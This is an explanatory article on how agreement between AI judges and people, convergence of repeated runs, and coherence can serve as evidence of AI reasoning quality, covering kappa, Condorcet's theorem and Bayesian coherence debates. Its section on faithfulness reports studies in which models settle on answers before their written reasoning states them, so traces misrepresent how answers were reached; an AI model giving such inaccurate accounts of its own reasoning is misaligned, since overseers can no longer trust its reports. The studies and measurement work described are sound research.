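# Agreement, convergence and coherence as measures of AI reasoning

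## What the three measures are and what they stand in for

Agreement, convergence and coherence are measures that researchers use to judge AI reasoning on questions that have no answer key. Checking a language model's answer to a school arithmetic problem takes seconds, but its advice on a contract dispute, its reading of ambiguous symptoms or its forecast for 2045 is much harder to check, because the truth may come out only years later, or never, and specialists may disagree about what would settle the matter. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardest cases, which it calls "conceptual" questions. Nobody can realistically obtain the true answer to these questions and no widely accepted method exists for resolving them, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. They include most of philosophy and parts of other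 fields, such as whether a formal model of voting captures what people mean by a fair result.

When evaluators cannot check a conclusion, they measure something they can observe instead. Agreement is how often a verdict on a piece of reasoning matches the verdict of human annotators. Convergence is how often repeated attempts, or different models, reach the same conclusion. Coherence is whether the parts of an account fit together, which they don't if, for example, a witness says she was in two towns at nine o'clock.

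All three measures are indirect, so a good score doesn't guarantee good reasoning. The trainee may have picked up the senior examiner's blind spots, the diner may misread the same smudged price every time, and a witness can rehearse a consistent lie. "Good reasoning" can also mean several things, so what a good score shows depends on which of them the measure stands in for.

### Four things "good reasoning" can mean

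Language models usually write out intermediate steps before or with their final answer. This text is the reasoning trace. Someone who says that a model reasons well may have in mind any of the following:

- correctness: the final answer is true, or matches a trustworthy answer key;
- step validity: each step of the trace follows from what came before and from the question;
- faithfulness: the trace reflects what actually led the model to its answer;
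- persuasiveness: a reader who goes through the trace comes away convinced.

A small problem shows how the three measures differ. A school buys 12 boxes of 8 pencils, gives 20 pencils away and shares the rest equally among 4 classes. How many pencils does each class get? Here are three possible traces.

| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Answer correct? | Valid steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
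| A | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 20 = 76 | 76 ÷ 4 = 19 | 19 each | yes | 4 of 4 |
| B | 12 × 8 = 98 | 98 − 20 = 76 | 76 ÷ 4 = 19 | 19 each | yes | 2 of 4 |
| C | 12 × 8 = 88 | 88 − 20 = 68 | 68 ÷ 4 = 17 | 17 each | no | 3 of 4 |

Trace B contains two errors that cancel out, so it reaches the right answer by luck. Trace C contains one error at the start, and every later step follows correctly. Its steps connect and never contradict one another, so it is also perfectly coherent, even though its answer is wrong. A marker who looks only at answers would rank B above C, and one who counts valid steps would do the reverse.

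The table does not show whether any of the traces is faithful. Suppose the model behind trace A had seen this puzzle in training and already had the answer 19 before writing any steps. Its steps would still be valid and its answer correct, but it would have reached the answer another way. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) suggest testing for this by changing a step that should affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes. If an experimenter changes step 2 of trace A to read 80 and the model continues from there, a model that relies on its steps should finish with 20. If it still writes 19, it probably did not use the steps to reach its answer.

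Persuasiveness depends on the reader as well as the text. If trace C also included the line "Check: 17 × 4 + 20 = 88, as in step 1," a hurried expert might well pass the trace because the check looks conscientious. The sum is right, but the check cannot catch the slip because it works back to the faulty number.

Researchers use "faithfulness" in different senses. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, point out that many use it for consistency between a text and its source, or between a step and earlier steps, rather than for whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. The benchmark *GRACE* (2026) also uses the word in the consistency sense, calling a step "unfaithful" if the supplied documents do not support it. In that benchmark, 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer.

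### Why researchers check traces as well as answers

The general argument for looking past the answer is that the same answer can come from very different processes. A model may have memorised the test item, picked up a pattern in how such questions are phrased, or worked the problem through. Nwadike and colleagues argue that accuracy figures cannot tell these apart, and so give little help to anyone who wants to know why a model failed or whether it will succeed on unfamiliar questions. They sort claims about reasoning by the evidence behind them. At level 0 the evaluator reports only whether answers are right. At level 1 the evaluator also publishes the traces without testing them. Level 2 requires a check on the steps themselves, and for this they define two scores over N traces. Let p<sub>j</sub> be the share of the steps in trace j that pass the check, and let c<sub>j</sub> be 1 if every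 step passes and 0 if any step fails. Then:

$$\text{SVR} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{VSR} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}{N}$$

The step validity rate (SVR) is the share of valid steps in each trace, averaged across traces. The verified solution rate (VSR) counts only traces in which every step passes. For the three pencil traces, accuracy is 2/3, SVR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.75)/3 = 0.75, and VSR is 1/3.

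Whether the gap between answers and steps matters in practice seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small language models on synthetic word problems for which a program can check every step. On problems of the size seen in training, right answers and valid traces nearly always went together. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had flawless grammar and arithmetic, and their only error was combining the wrong quantities, which a skimming reader misses. The team also trained models on traces that belonged to other problems. These models produced no valid traces but still correctly answered 82% of problems of the size seen in training, mostly the short ones.

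Frontier models seem to reach right answers by sounder reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by three leading models to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard problems. The final answer was right in 154 solutions, 24 of which contained a reasoning error. Most of these errors did no harm because the model repaired them, they concerned a side remark, or the answer did not depend on them. The argument for the correct answer failed in only two solutions. This suggests that a right answer from a strong model is a fairly good sign of a sound argument, at least in physics. This sign is of little use when there is no answer key, because the evaluator doesn't know whether the answer is right. Answer keys can also be unreliable, since 16 of the 99 physics questions that the team reviewed closely had a reference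 answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

The main objection to grading traces is that they may be unfaithful. There is good evidence for this, though mostly from models well below the frontier. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared nine open-weight models' internal signals with their written steps and found that the models had often settled on an answer before the trace stated it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step mattered by cutting the trace after it and letting the model finish 50 times. In one geometry solution, two sentences of self-doubt looked almost interchangeable, but one left the chance of reaching the model's final answer unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. AI systems that read the text were only partly able to identify the important steps.

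Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces can be unfaithful and reply that faithfulness is something to measure and improve. This seems right, but the check that level 2 requires is a harder problem. Arithmetic, formal proofs and computer code can be checked mechanically, but a legal or philosophical argument has to be judged by a person or a model applying a rubric, which Nwadike and colleagues treat as weaker evidence. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful about such judgments. They work from the assumption that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that a given objection to it is relevant, central or confused, which would make arguments easier to rate than conclusions. Even if they are right, the evaluator is then checking whether raters agree instead of checking an answer.

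### Reliability and validity

Measurement specialists distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is whether an instrument gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement or another rater makes it. Validity is whether the measurement supports the claim someone bases on it.

A reliable measure can be valid for one claim and not for another. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too heavy, a woman who weighs 70 kilos will get a reading of 72 every time, and repeating the measurement won't expose the fault. The scale is reliable, but its reading is not valid evidence that she weighs 72 kilos. It can still show that she has lost three kilos since January, because the same error is in both readings and cancels out.

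Psychologists developed formal tests of validity for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025). Reasoning ability can't be observed directly either. One standard test compares the score with an outside criterion, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists among the basic forms of evidence, but that criterion is missing when there is no answer key. AI evaluation has a weak record on validity even where better evidence was available. In a review of 445 language-model benchmarks summarised in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

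Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that models can give consistent verdicts while missing changes that matter. They asked seven language models to judge whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed the correct verdict, for instance by removing a hedge or widening the population the claim covered. The models' thresholds were set to keep verdicts steady when only the wording changed. Verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the wording edits, but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. A researcher who tested only for consistency would have rated these models highly.

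### AI judges and the usual validation study

The models in that experiment were acting as AI judges, which are language models that grade another model's output. A judge receives the question, the answer or trace and usually a written rubric, and returns a label or score. Judges are popular because expert time is scarce. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found that the share using AI judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation at 43%. *VADE* (2026) uses judges in law, medicine, finance and energy. Two grade every answer independently, and a third rules when they differ. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses judges on dilemmas, which have no answer key. They score how well a model defends its reasoning, based on whether its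 claims are acceptable, relevant and sufficient.

Researchers usually run a validation study to check whether a judge's verdicts can be trusted. They draw a sample of outputs, often balanced across topics and models, and one or more people label it using the judge's rubric, ideally without seeing its verdicts. These human labels serve as the reference. If there are several annotators, the researchers combine their labels by majority vote or have an extra person settle disputes. They then run the judge on the same sample and report the agreement rate, which is the share of items on which the judge matches the reference, often with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Many also report how often the humans agreed with each other and treat that as the standard for the judge to meet.

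The amount of human checking behind the final figure varies widely. *SciIntBench* (2026) had three annotators label 1,000 responses, while *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) had one expert label 320. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators covered 90 items. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. For the medical study *From Small to Large* (2026), a single expert checked 50 verdicts and agreed with 49. Many researchers skip this check. Yang and colleagues found an explicit comparison between judge and humans in only 16% of the 2025 papers, roughly a third of those that used a judge.

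Researchers tend to treat high agreement between a model judge and people as evidence that the judge is reliable. *AMA-Bench* (2026) reports that its judge matched the human labels on 92.67% of 300 items, "indicating reliable alignment with human judgment". *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) supports using its judges at scale on the grounds that they agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. It is reasonable to conclude from such results that a judge can stand in for annotators on the same task and rubric, but they don't show whether the annotators were right. A judge can also agree with people on most items and still miss most of what it should catch. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a panel of models checking a grammar benchmark agreed with people about 95% of the time, yet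 it flagged only 1.7% of the items when 5.5% were flawed.

### An evaluator with 100 traces

Suppose an evaluator wants to report that a model reasons well, and has 100 of its reasoning traces, each on a different question from law, philosophy or clinical practice. None of the questions has an answer key. Three experts label every trace sound or unsound, and the majority vote becomes the reference label. An AI judge labels the same traces and agrees with the reference label on 90. The evaluator can also rerun the model on each question to see whether it reaches the same conclusion, and score each trace for coherence.

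Getting from the 90 matches to that report takes several inferences. The judge must be applying the experts' standard, not just calling nearly every trace sound in a sample where nearly every trace is sound. The experts' labels must reflect whether the steps are valid, not how convincing the prose is. Experts must also be able to label traces consistently. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether a physics answer was correct and 86% on whether the trace contained an error, but only 43% on which step went wrong first, even though the subject has definite answers. If "reasons well" is also supposed to mean that the traces show how the model reached its conclusions, the experts' labels can't establish this, because experts can't judge a trace's faithfulness by reading it. Finally, the evaluator presumably cares about questions beyond these 100,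 and has to show that the sample resembles them.

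## When agreement or coherence makes a conclusion more probable

An expert's verdict on a trace, the answer from a repeated run and a single statement in a witness's story are all reports that may be right or wrong, so the same probability theory applies to each. How much matching reports should raise confidence depends on how strong the evidence from each report is on its own and whether the reports could have matched for some reason other than being true.

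### Two reports of one claim

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5, and a witness will report it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Her report is 1.5 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5. By Bayes's theorem, the odds on the claim after a report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Even odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60.

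If a second witness with the same habits reports the claim independently, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.69. If she merely copies the first witness, she would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.60. If she copies half the time and otherwise judges for herself, she will repeat the claim with probability 0.8 when it is true and 0.7 when it is false, so her report raises the probability to 0.63.

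"Independent" here means conditional independence: given the truth, one source's report tells nothing further about another's. With A for the claim, ¬A for its being false, and E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub> for the two reports, the condition is:

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) = P(E_2 \mid A) \qquad\qquad P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A) = P(E_2 \mid \neg A)$$

Conditionally independent reports are usually still correlated. In the example, the first witness's report raises the chance that the second will report the same claim from 0.50 to 0.52, because it makes the claim more likely to be true. In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, the philosopher Erik Olsson (2002) describes two robbery witnesses, Peter and Helen, who have never communicated. If Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal, Helen is more likely to say that Robert has a gun, because criminals are more likely to have guns.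 Conditional independence rules out only correlation that would remain if we already knew whether the claims were true. Witnesses who collude violate this condition, but so do two doctors who learned from the same mistaken textbook, even if they never speak to each other.

### Majorities and correlated errors

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 what independence does for a vote. Suppose an odd number n of people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability p, and their votes are conditionally independent. The chance that the majority is right is:

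$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to voters who choose independently between two answers, each with probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 as the number of voters grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of three voters is right 65% of the time, a majority of 25 about 85% and a majority of 101 about 98%. If p is below one half, larger groups do worse. With p = 0.4, a majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time.

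Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A voter who is right on 60% of questions may get nearly all the easy ones right and nearly all the hard ones wrong. If all the voters find the same questions hard, their errors will be correlated even if they haven't influenced one another.

A common way to allow for this is to convert the votes into an effective number of votes, which is how many independent votes would carry the same information. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let r be the error correlation between any two voters. If v is the variance of one voter's score, the variance of the share of wrong votes is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With m independent voters it would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

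$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

At r = 0.1, 25 votes count as about 7.4 independent ones. At r = 0.6, they count as about 1.6 (25/15.4), and adding voters hardly helps because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.67 here. Correlated errors are also a practical problem for language models, and researchers have measured them.

The formula holds only if all voters are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation. It also measures information by how steady the share of wrong votes is, not by how often the majority is right. Suppose 25 voters each have a 60% chance of being right on any question. On 60% of questions they all repeat one person's answer, and on the other 40% they judge independently. The error correlation is exactly 0.6, so the formula gives 1.6 effective votes. Yet the majority is right about 70% of the time, slightly more often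 than a majority of five independent voters with the same accuracy. Other patterns with the same correlation give other figures, so the effective number is best read as a rough discount on the number of votes. It also doesn't show whether the voters are better than chance.

### Lewis and BonJour on unreliable witnesses

In the examples so far, agreement helped because each source was at least slightly informative. Two American philosophers, C. I. Lewis and Laurence BonJour, disagreed about whether agreement can help without this. Their dispute grew out of an old problem about knowledge, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. If every belief needs another belief to justify it, the chain of reasons never ends. Foundationalists end the chain with beliefs that have some support of their own. Coherentists reply that beliefs are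 justified by how well they fit together, but they then have to explain why a well-constructed novel isn't evidence that its events happened.

In 1946 Lewis argued that "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" can make that story highly probable, even if each report alone supports it only slightly. Witnesses giving false reports could have told many other stories, so they would be unlikely to agree by chance. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing the one white marble from a very large lot several times in a row. He wanted to defend our trust in memory this way, but he thought no amount of agreement would help unless each memory already had some credibility on its own.

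In 1985 BonJour accepted the example but rejected the condition. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even when everyone knows the witnesses are habitual liars.

### Why worthless reports stay worthless together

Olsson showed that Lewis was right if "no credibility" means that a report leaves the probability of its content unchanged. The proof starts with two conditionally independent reports of the same claim A. Neither report alone changes the probability of A, so P(A | E<sub>1</sub>) = P(A) and P(A | E<sub>2</sub>) = P(A). All the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

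1. By Bayes's theorem, P(A | E<sub>1</sub>) = P(E<sub>1</sub> | A)P(A)/P(E<sub>1</sub>). Since this equals P(A), P(E<sub>1</sub> | A) must equal P(E<sub>1</sub>). The same reasoning gives P(E<sub>1</sub> | ¬A) = P(E<sub>1</sub>), and both results hold for E<sub>2</sub> as well. Each witness is just as likely to make the report whether the claim is true or false.
2. By conditional independence, P(E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub> | A) = P(E<sub>1</sub> | A)P(E<sub>2</sub> | A), which by step 1 is P(E<sub>1</sub>)P(E<sub>2</sub>). Given ¬A, the result is the same.
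3. Averaging over the two cases, P(E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>) = P(E<sub>1</sub>)P(E<sub>2</sub>)[P(A) + P(¬A)] = P(E<sub>1</sub>)P(E<sub>2</sub>).
4. By Bayes's theorem again, P(A | E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>) = P(E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub> | A)P(A)/P(E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>). The two products cancel and leave P(A).

A report with no credibility of its own has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying ones together still gives 1, so agreement among any number of such witnesses adds no support. Michael Huemer proved this for matching reports in 1997. Olsson extended the result to reports with different contents, such as Helen's about the gun and Peter's about the criminal career, so it also covers stories that merely fit together. If each report does have some credibility, conditional independence guarantees that two matching reports are stronger evidence than either alone.

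### Roche's and Huemer's replies

Many people find this hard to believe in a concrete case. William Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), imagines ten equally likely suspects and twenty witnesses who independently name Smith. If the witnesses are worthless in Olsson's sense, the probability that Smith is guilty remains 0.1. Roche, following Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji, explains that there is one way to name the culprit and nine ways to name someone else, so a worthless witness must be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. People who find the result absurd are probably imagining witnesses who are as likely to be honest as not. One such witness would raise the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second would raise it to 0.9.

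Roche thinks BonJour had something like this in mind. On his reading, a report has no credibility if the probability of its content is 0.5 after the report, and negative credibility if the probability is lower. BonJour's claim then holds in many cases. Suppose each witness lies with probability 0.8. One report that Smith is guilty raises the probability of his guilt only to 0.2, so he is still probably innocent, but five matching reports raise it to about 0.86. The claim still fails for witnesses who always lie, because any report naming Smith would show that he is innocent. Olsson objects that reports of this kind do raise the probability of what they say, which is the starting credibility BonJour said he didn't need. Roche answers that coherentists deny only that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs. They can accept that a belief is more likely to be true because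 someone holds it.

Huemer came to doubt his own proof, and in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 article, he argues that conditional independence is stricter than coherentists need. The condition was meant to rule out copying, but a weaker one is enough for that. It requires only that, once one witness has asserted the claim, the other is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5. If it is false, each witness tosses a coin to decide whether to assert it. If it is true, both assert it with probability 0.4, both stay silent with probability 0.4, and exactly one asserts it with probability 0.2. Each witness then asserts the claim half the time whether or not it is true, so one witness's assertion alone is no evidence for it. If both assert it, its probability rises to 0.62.

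Huemer points out that, under his weaker condition, the probability also rises to 0.62 if both witnesses stay silent, and two silences shouldn't count as evidence for a claim. He therefore changes the definition of a report that lacks credibility as well. A report now lacks credibility if the claim's probability stays at its prior when one witness asserts the claim and the other doesn't.

The ordinary witnesses from the start, who report the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, already satisfy this definition. One report and one silence leave the claim's probability at 0.50, and two reports raise it to 0.69. But one report heard before anyone has asked the other witness raises it to 0.60, so each witness still has the individual credibility that Lewis required. The same holds for any numbers that meet Huemer's revised conditions. Lewis's position therefore seems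 stronger, at least for witnesses without unusual links between their reports. There may be other exceptions. Duddy (2014), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the result does not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details.

### Two ways to score coherence

Lewis and BonJour argued about whether coherence can raise probability at all. A further question is whether more coherence means more probability, and answering it requires measuring coherence numerically. Philosophers do this by scoring how well the contents of several reports fit together. This kind of coherence is unrelated to probabilistic coherence, which means that someone's stated probabilities obey the laws of probability.

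David Glass and Olsson each proposed an overlap measure in 2002. Shogenji had published a different one in 1999. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", they are:

$$C_{\text{overlap}}(A,B) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A \vee B)} \qquad\qquad C_{\text{Shogenji}}(A,B) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

The overlap measure takes the chance that both contents are true as a share of the chance that at least one is, so it runs from 0 to 1. Shogenji's measure compares the chance that both are true with what it would be if the contents were unrelated. A score of 1 is neutral, and there is no upper limit. Here are both measures for pairs of witnesses to the crime with ten equally likely suspects:

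| One witness says | The other says | Chance both are true | Overlap | Shogenji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Smith | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Smith, Jones or Brown | Smith, Jones or Brown | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Smith, Jones or Brown | Smith, Clark or Davis | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Smith | Jones | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability that both reports are true is not a useful measure of coherence, because it is the same when two witnesses each name only Smith as when they give different lists that have only Smith in common. Shogenji's measure gives a higher score to two witnesses who name the same man than to two who name the same three, while the overlap measure gives both pairs the same score. Olsson suggests that the overlap measure captures how fully reports agree, and that Shogenji's captures how striking their agreement is.

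Shogenji's measure and the overlap measure also diverge as witnesses are added. If a third witness names Smith, Shogenji's score rises from 10 to 100 while the overlap stays at 1. Olsson uses a die to show why this matters. If two onlookers both report that a one came up, their overlap is 1. If 99 of 100 onlookers report a one and the last reports "a one or a two", the overlap is only 0.5, even though anyone would trust the hundred more.

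### The impossibility results

Philosophers call a measure of coherence truth-conducive if a more coherent set of reports is always more likely to be true as a whole. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence lacks this property, because adding an explanation to a set makes it more coherent but also adds another claim that could be false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together better once we add "Tweety is a penguin", but all three statements together can't be more likely to be true than the first two.

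Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this compares bare statements and ignores that somebody reported them. The penguin report is further evidence, so the larger set can be more probable given all the reports. A fair test therefore compares probabilities given the reports, and assumes that the witnesses are conditionally independent, each have some credibility, and are equally reliable in both sets. Two separate proofs show that no measure of the usual kind always passes even this test.

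Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, assume that a coherence score depends only on the probabilities of the contents. Let a<sub>i</sub> be the prior probability that exactly i of the n reported claims are false. Let x be the probability of a report if its content is false, divided by its probability if the content is true, so that a low x means a good witness. Then:

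$$P(\text{all true} \mid \text{all reported}) = \frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_nx^n}$$

They compare two sets of three claims, here called S and T, which have the same prior probability of being true as a whole:

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, given weak witnesses (x = 0.5) | All true, given strong witnesses (x = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
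| T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Strong witnesses seldom make two mistakes in three reports, so the main alternative to all three claims being true is that one is false, which is more likely in S than in T. Weak witnesses may well make two mistakes, and T has most of its probability on two claims being false. The claims in S are therefore more likely than those in T to all be true when the witnesses are weak, but less likely when they are strong.

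A coherence ranking has to place S at least as high as T, or T at least as high as S. A ranking that favours S fails when the witnesses are strong, and one that favours T fails when they are weak. The overlap measure gives S 0.11 and T 0.05, so it fails when the witnesses are strong. Shogenji's measure gives S 2.2 and T 0.7 if the three claims in each set are equally probable, so it fails in the same way. The problem doesn't arise for pairs of claims with the same joint prior, for which Bovens and Hartmann show that all existing measures rank the more probable pair higher.

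The proof in Olsson's *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005) needs only two witnesses who report the same claim. Each is completely reliable with probability r, and otherwise makes the report with probability h whether or not the claim is true, where h is also the claim's prior. Nobody knows which kind of witness they are dealing with. The probability of the claim given both reports is:

$$P(A \mid E_1, E_2) = \frac{\left(h + r(1-h)\right)^2}{h + r^2(1-h)}$$

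If r = 0.1, two reports raise the probability of a claim with a prior of 0.1 to 0.33, and that of a claim with a prior of 0.5 to 0.60. If r = 0.5, they raise the first to 0.93 and the second to 0.90. The initially less likely claim then ends up more probable because two unreliable witnesses would seldom both report it, so their agreement is good evidence that they are reliable.

Shogenji's measure gives agreement on the unlikely claim a score of 10 and agreement on the other claim a score of 2. This ranking is wrong when r = 0.1, and the reverse ranking is wrong when r = 0.5. Olsson proves that every measure whose score for two matching reports varies with the prior is wrong in some case of this kind. His proof doesn't apply to the overlap measure, which gives all such pairs a score of 1, but Bovens and Hartmann's proof does.

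### Replies to the impossibility results

Most replies concern what a fair comparison should hold constant. Bovens and Hartmann fix the reliability of the witnesses and the joint prior. Olsson fixes the probability that a witness is reliable but lets the claim's prior vary, because he considers it too closely tied to coherence to be a separate factor. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that other plausible conditions avoid Bovens and Hartmann's result. Huemer would also fix the prior of each individual claim. That rules out comparing S with T, because if the claims within each set are equally probable, each claim has a prior of 0.28 in S and 0.42 in T.

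Huemer concludes that the theorem can then no longer be proved. He is right about sets of three claims, but with four, which set is more probable can again depend on the strength of the witnesses. Suppose the probabilities that none, one, two, three or four claims are false are 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.20 in one set, and 0.05, 0.23, 0.19, 0.48 and 0.05 in another. Every claim in both sets can have the same prior, about 0.44. With strong witnesses (x = 0.1), the probability that all four claims are true, given the witnesses' reports, is 0.674 for the first set and 0.663 for the second. With weak witnesses (x = 0.5), it is 0.178 for the first and 0.181 for the second. One could hold more quantities fixed, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this risks making coherence truth-conducive by definition.

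Another reply is that coherence depends on more than the contents of the reports. Huemer points out that a witness who says the same thing twice produces the same contents as two independent witnesses who say it once each, but only the two witnesses provide extra support. A review of Olsson's *Against Coherence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that coherentists also count explanatory connections, which may not reduce to probabilities. These points are reasonable, but a score that depends on how the reports came about can't be calculated from the reports alone, and someone who already knows that the sources are independent has much of the information that coherence was supposed to provide. Bovens and Hartmann themselves would give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked, so on their view there may be no answer to whether S or T is more coherent.

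The impossibility results concern what holds in every case, so a measure that sometimes fails can still be a useful guide. Staffan Angere tested this with computer simulations published in 2007 and 2008. For almost all the established measures, greater coherence went with greater probability in most cases, though some measures did better than others. How often this happens outside a simulation depends on how closely real cases resemble the simulated ones.

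Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, propose that greater coherence can make it more probable that the sources are reliable, even when it doesn't make their reports more probable, as when two witnesses agree on an unlikely claim. Stefan Schubert later proved that this doesn't hold in general for any measure of coherence. Incoherence is easier to interpret, because reports that contradict one another can't all be true, however reliable their sources seem.

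## Measuring agreement between an AI judge and human annotators

When experts call most traces sound, an AI judge that calls nearly every trace sound can match them without being able to tell good traces from bad ones. Statisticians have several measures for distinguishing this kind of agreement from skill. Each leaves something out, so a single figure can make a judge look better or worse than it is.

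### Agreement by chance

Suppose the experts find 95 of 100 traces sound and the judge passes all 100. The agreement rate is 95%, although the judge caught none of the five unsound traces.

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement rate with what chance would produce. Let p<sub>o</sub> be the observed agreement rate. Let p<sub>e</sub> be the rate we would expect if the judge and the experts each kept their overall shares of "sound" and "unsound" labels but handed them out at random. Then:

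$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for agreement below chance. The judge that passes everything calls 100% of traces sound and the experts call 95% sound, so the agreement expected by chance, p<sub>e</sub>, is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

Chance agreement is easy to underestimate. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters choosing between two labels, each using the first label for 95% of items. They would agree 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed rate of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

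In practice, some judges pass every response. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge checked 105 responses for inaccurate descriptions and matched the researchers' labels on 102, but it passed all 105 and so missed the three that the researchers considered inaccurate. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had AI judges decide whether medical answers recommended lab tests or a specialist. Two of the judges agreed on 97.58% of answers but had a kappa of 0.000, because nearly all the answers got a "no" and the judges did not agree on which ones deserved a "yes".

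### Why 90% agreement can give different kappas

Here are two validation samples of 100 traces. In the first, the experts find half of the traces unsound:

| | Experts: sound | Experts: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: sound | 45 | 5 |
| Judge: unsound | 5 | 45 |

In the second, they find only 10 unsound:

| | Experts: sound | Experts: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: sound | 85 | 5 |
| Judge: unsound | 5 | 5 |

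Suppose an AI judge and a human annotator agree on 90% of the items in each of two datasets. In the first, each labels half the items as flawed, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. In the second, each labels only 10% as flawed, so chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

One reading is that this judge deserves its lower kappa because it has a real weakness. When 90% of traces are sound, a judge can reach 90% agreement by labelling every trace sound. This judge caught only 5 of the 10 unsound traces, whereas the judge in the balanced sample caught 45 of 50.

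The other reading is that kappa falls when flaws are rare, even if the judge is just as good. The two tables can't show this because their judges differ in skill. Suppose one judge catches nine in ten unsound traces and passes nine in ten sound ones. On the balanced sample, it produces the first table and a kappa of 0.80. On a sample of 10 unsound and 90 sound traces, it catches 9 of the unsound ones and wrongly flags 9 of the sound ones. Agreement is still 90%, but kappa drops to 0.59. With 1 unsound trace in 100, kappa would be about 0.14. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, reports this "kappa paradox" in its own ratings and traces it to a 1990 article by Feinstein and Cicchetti.

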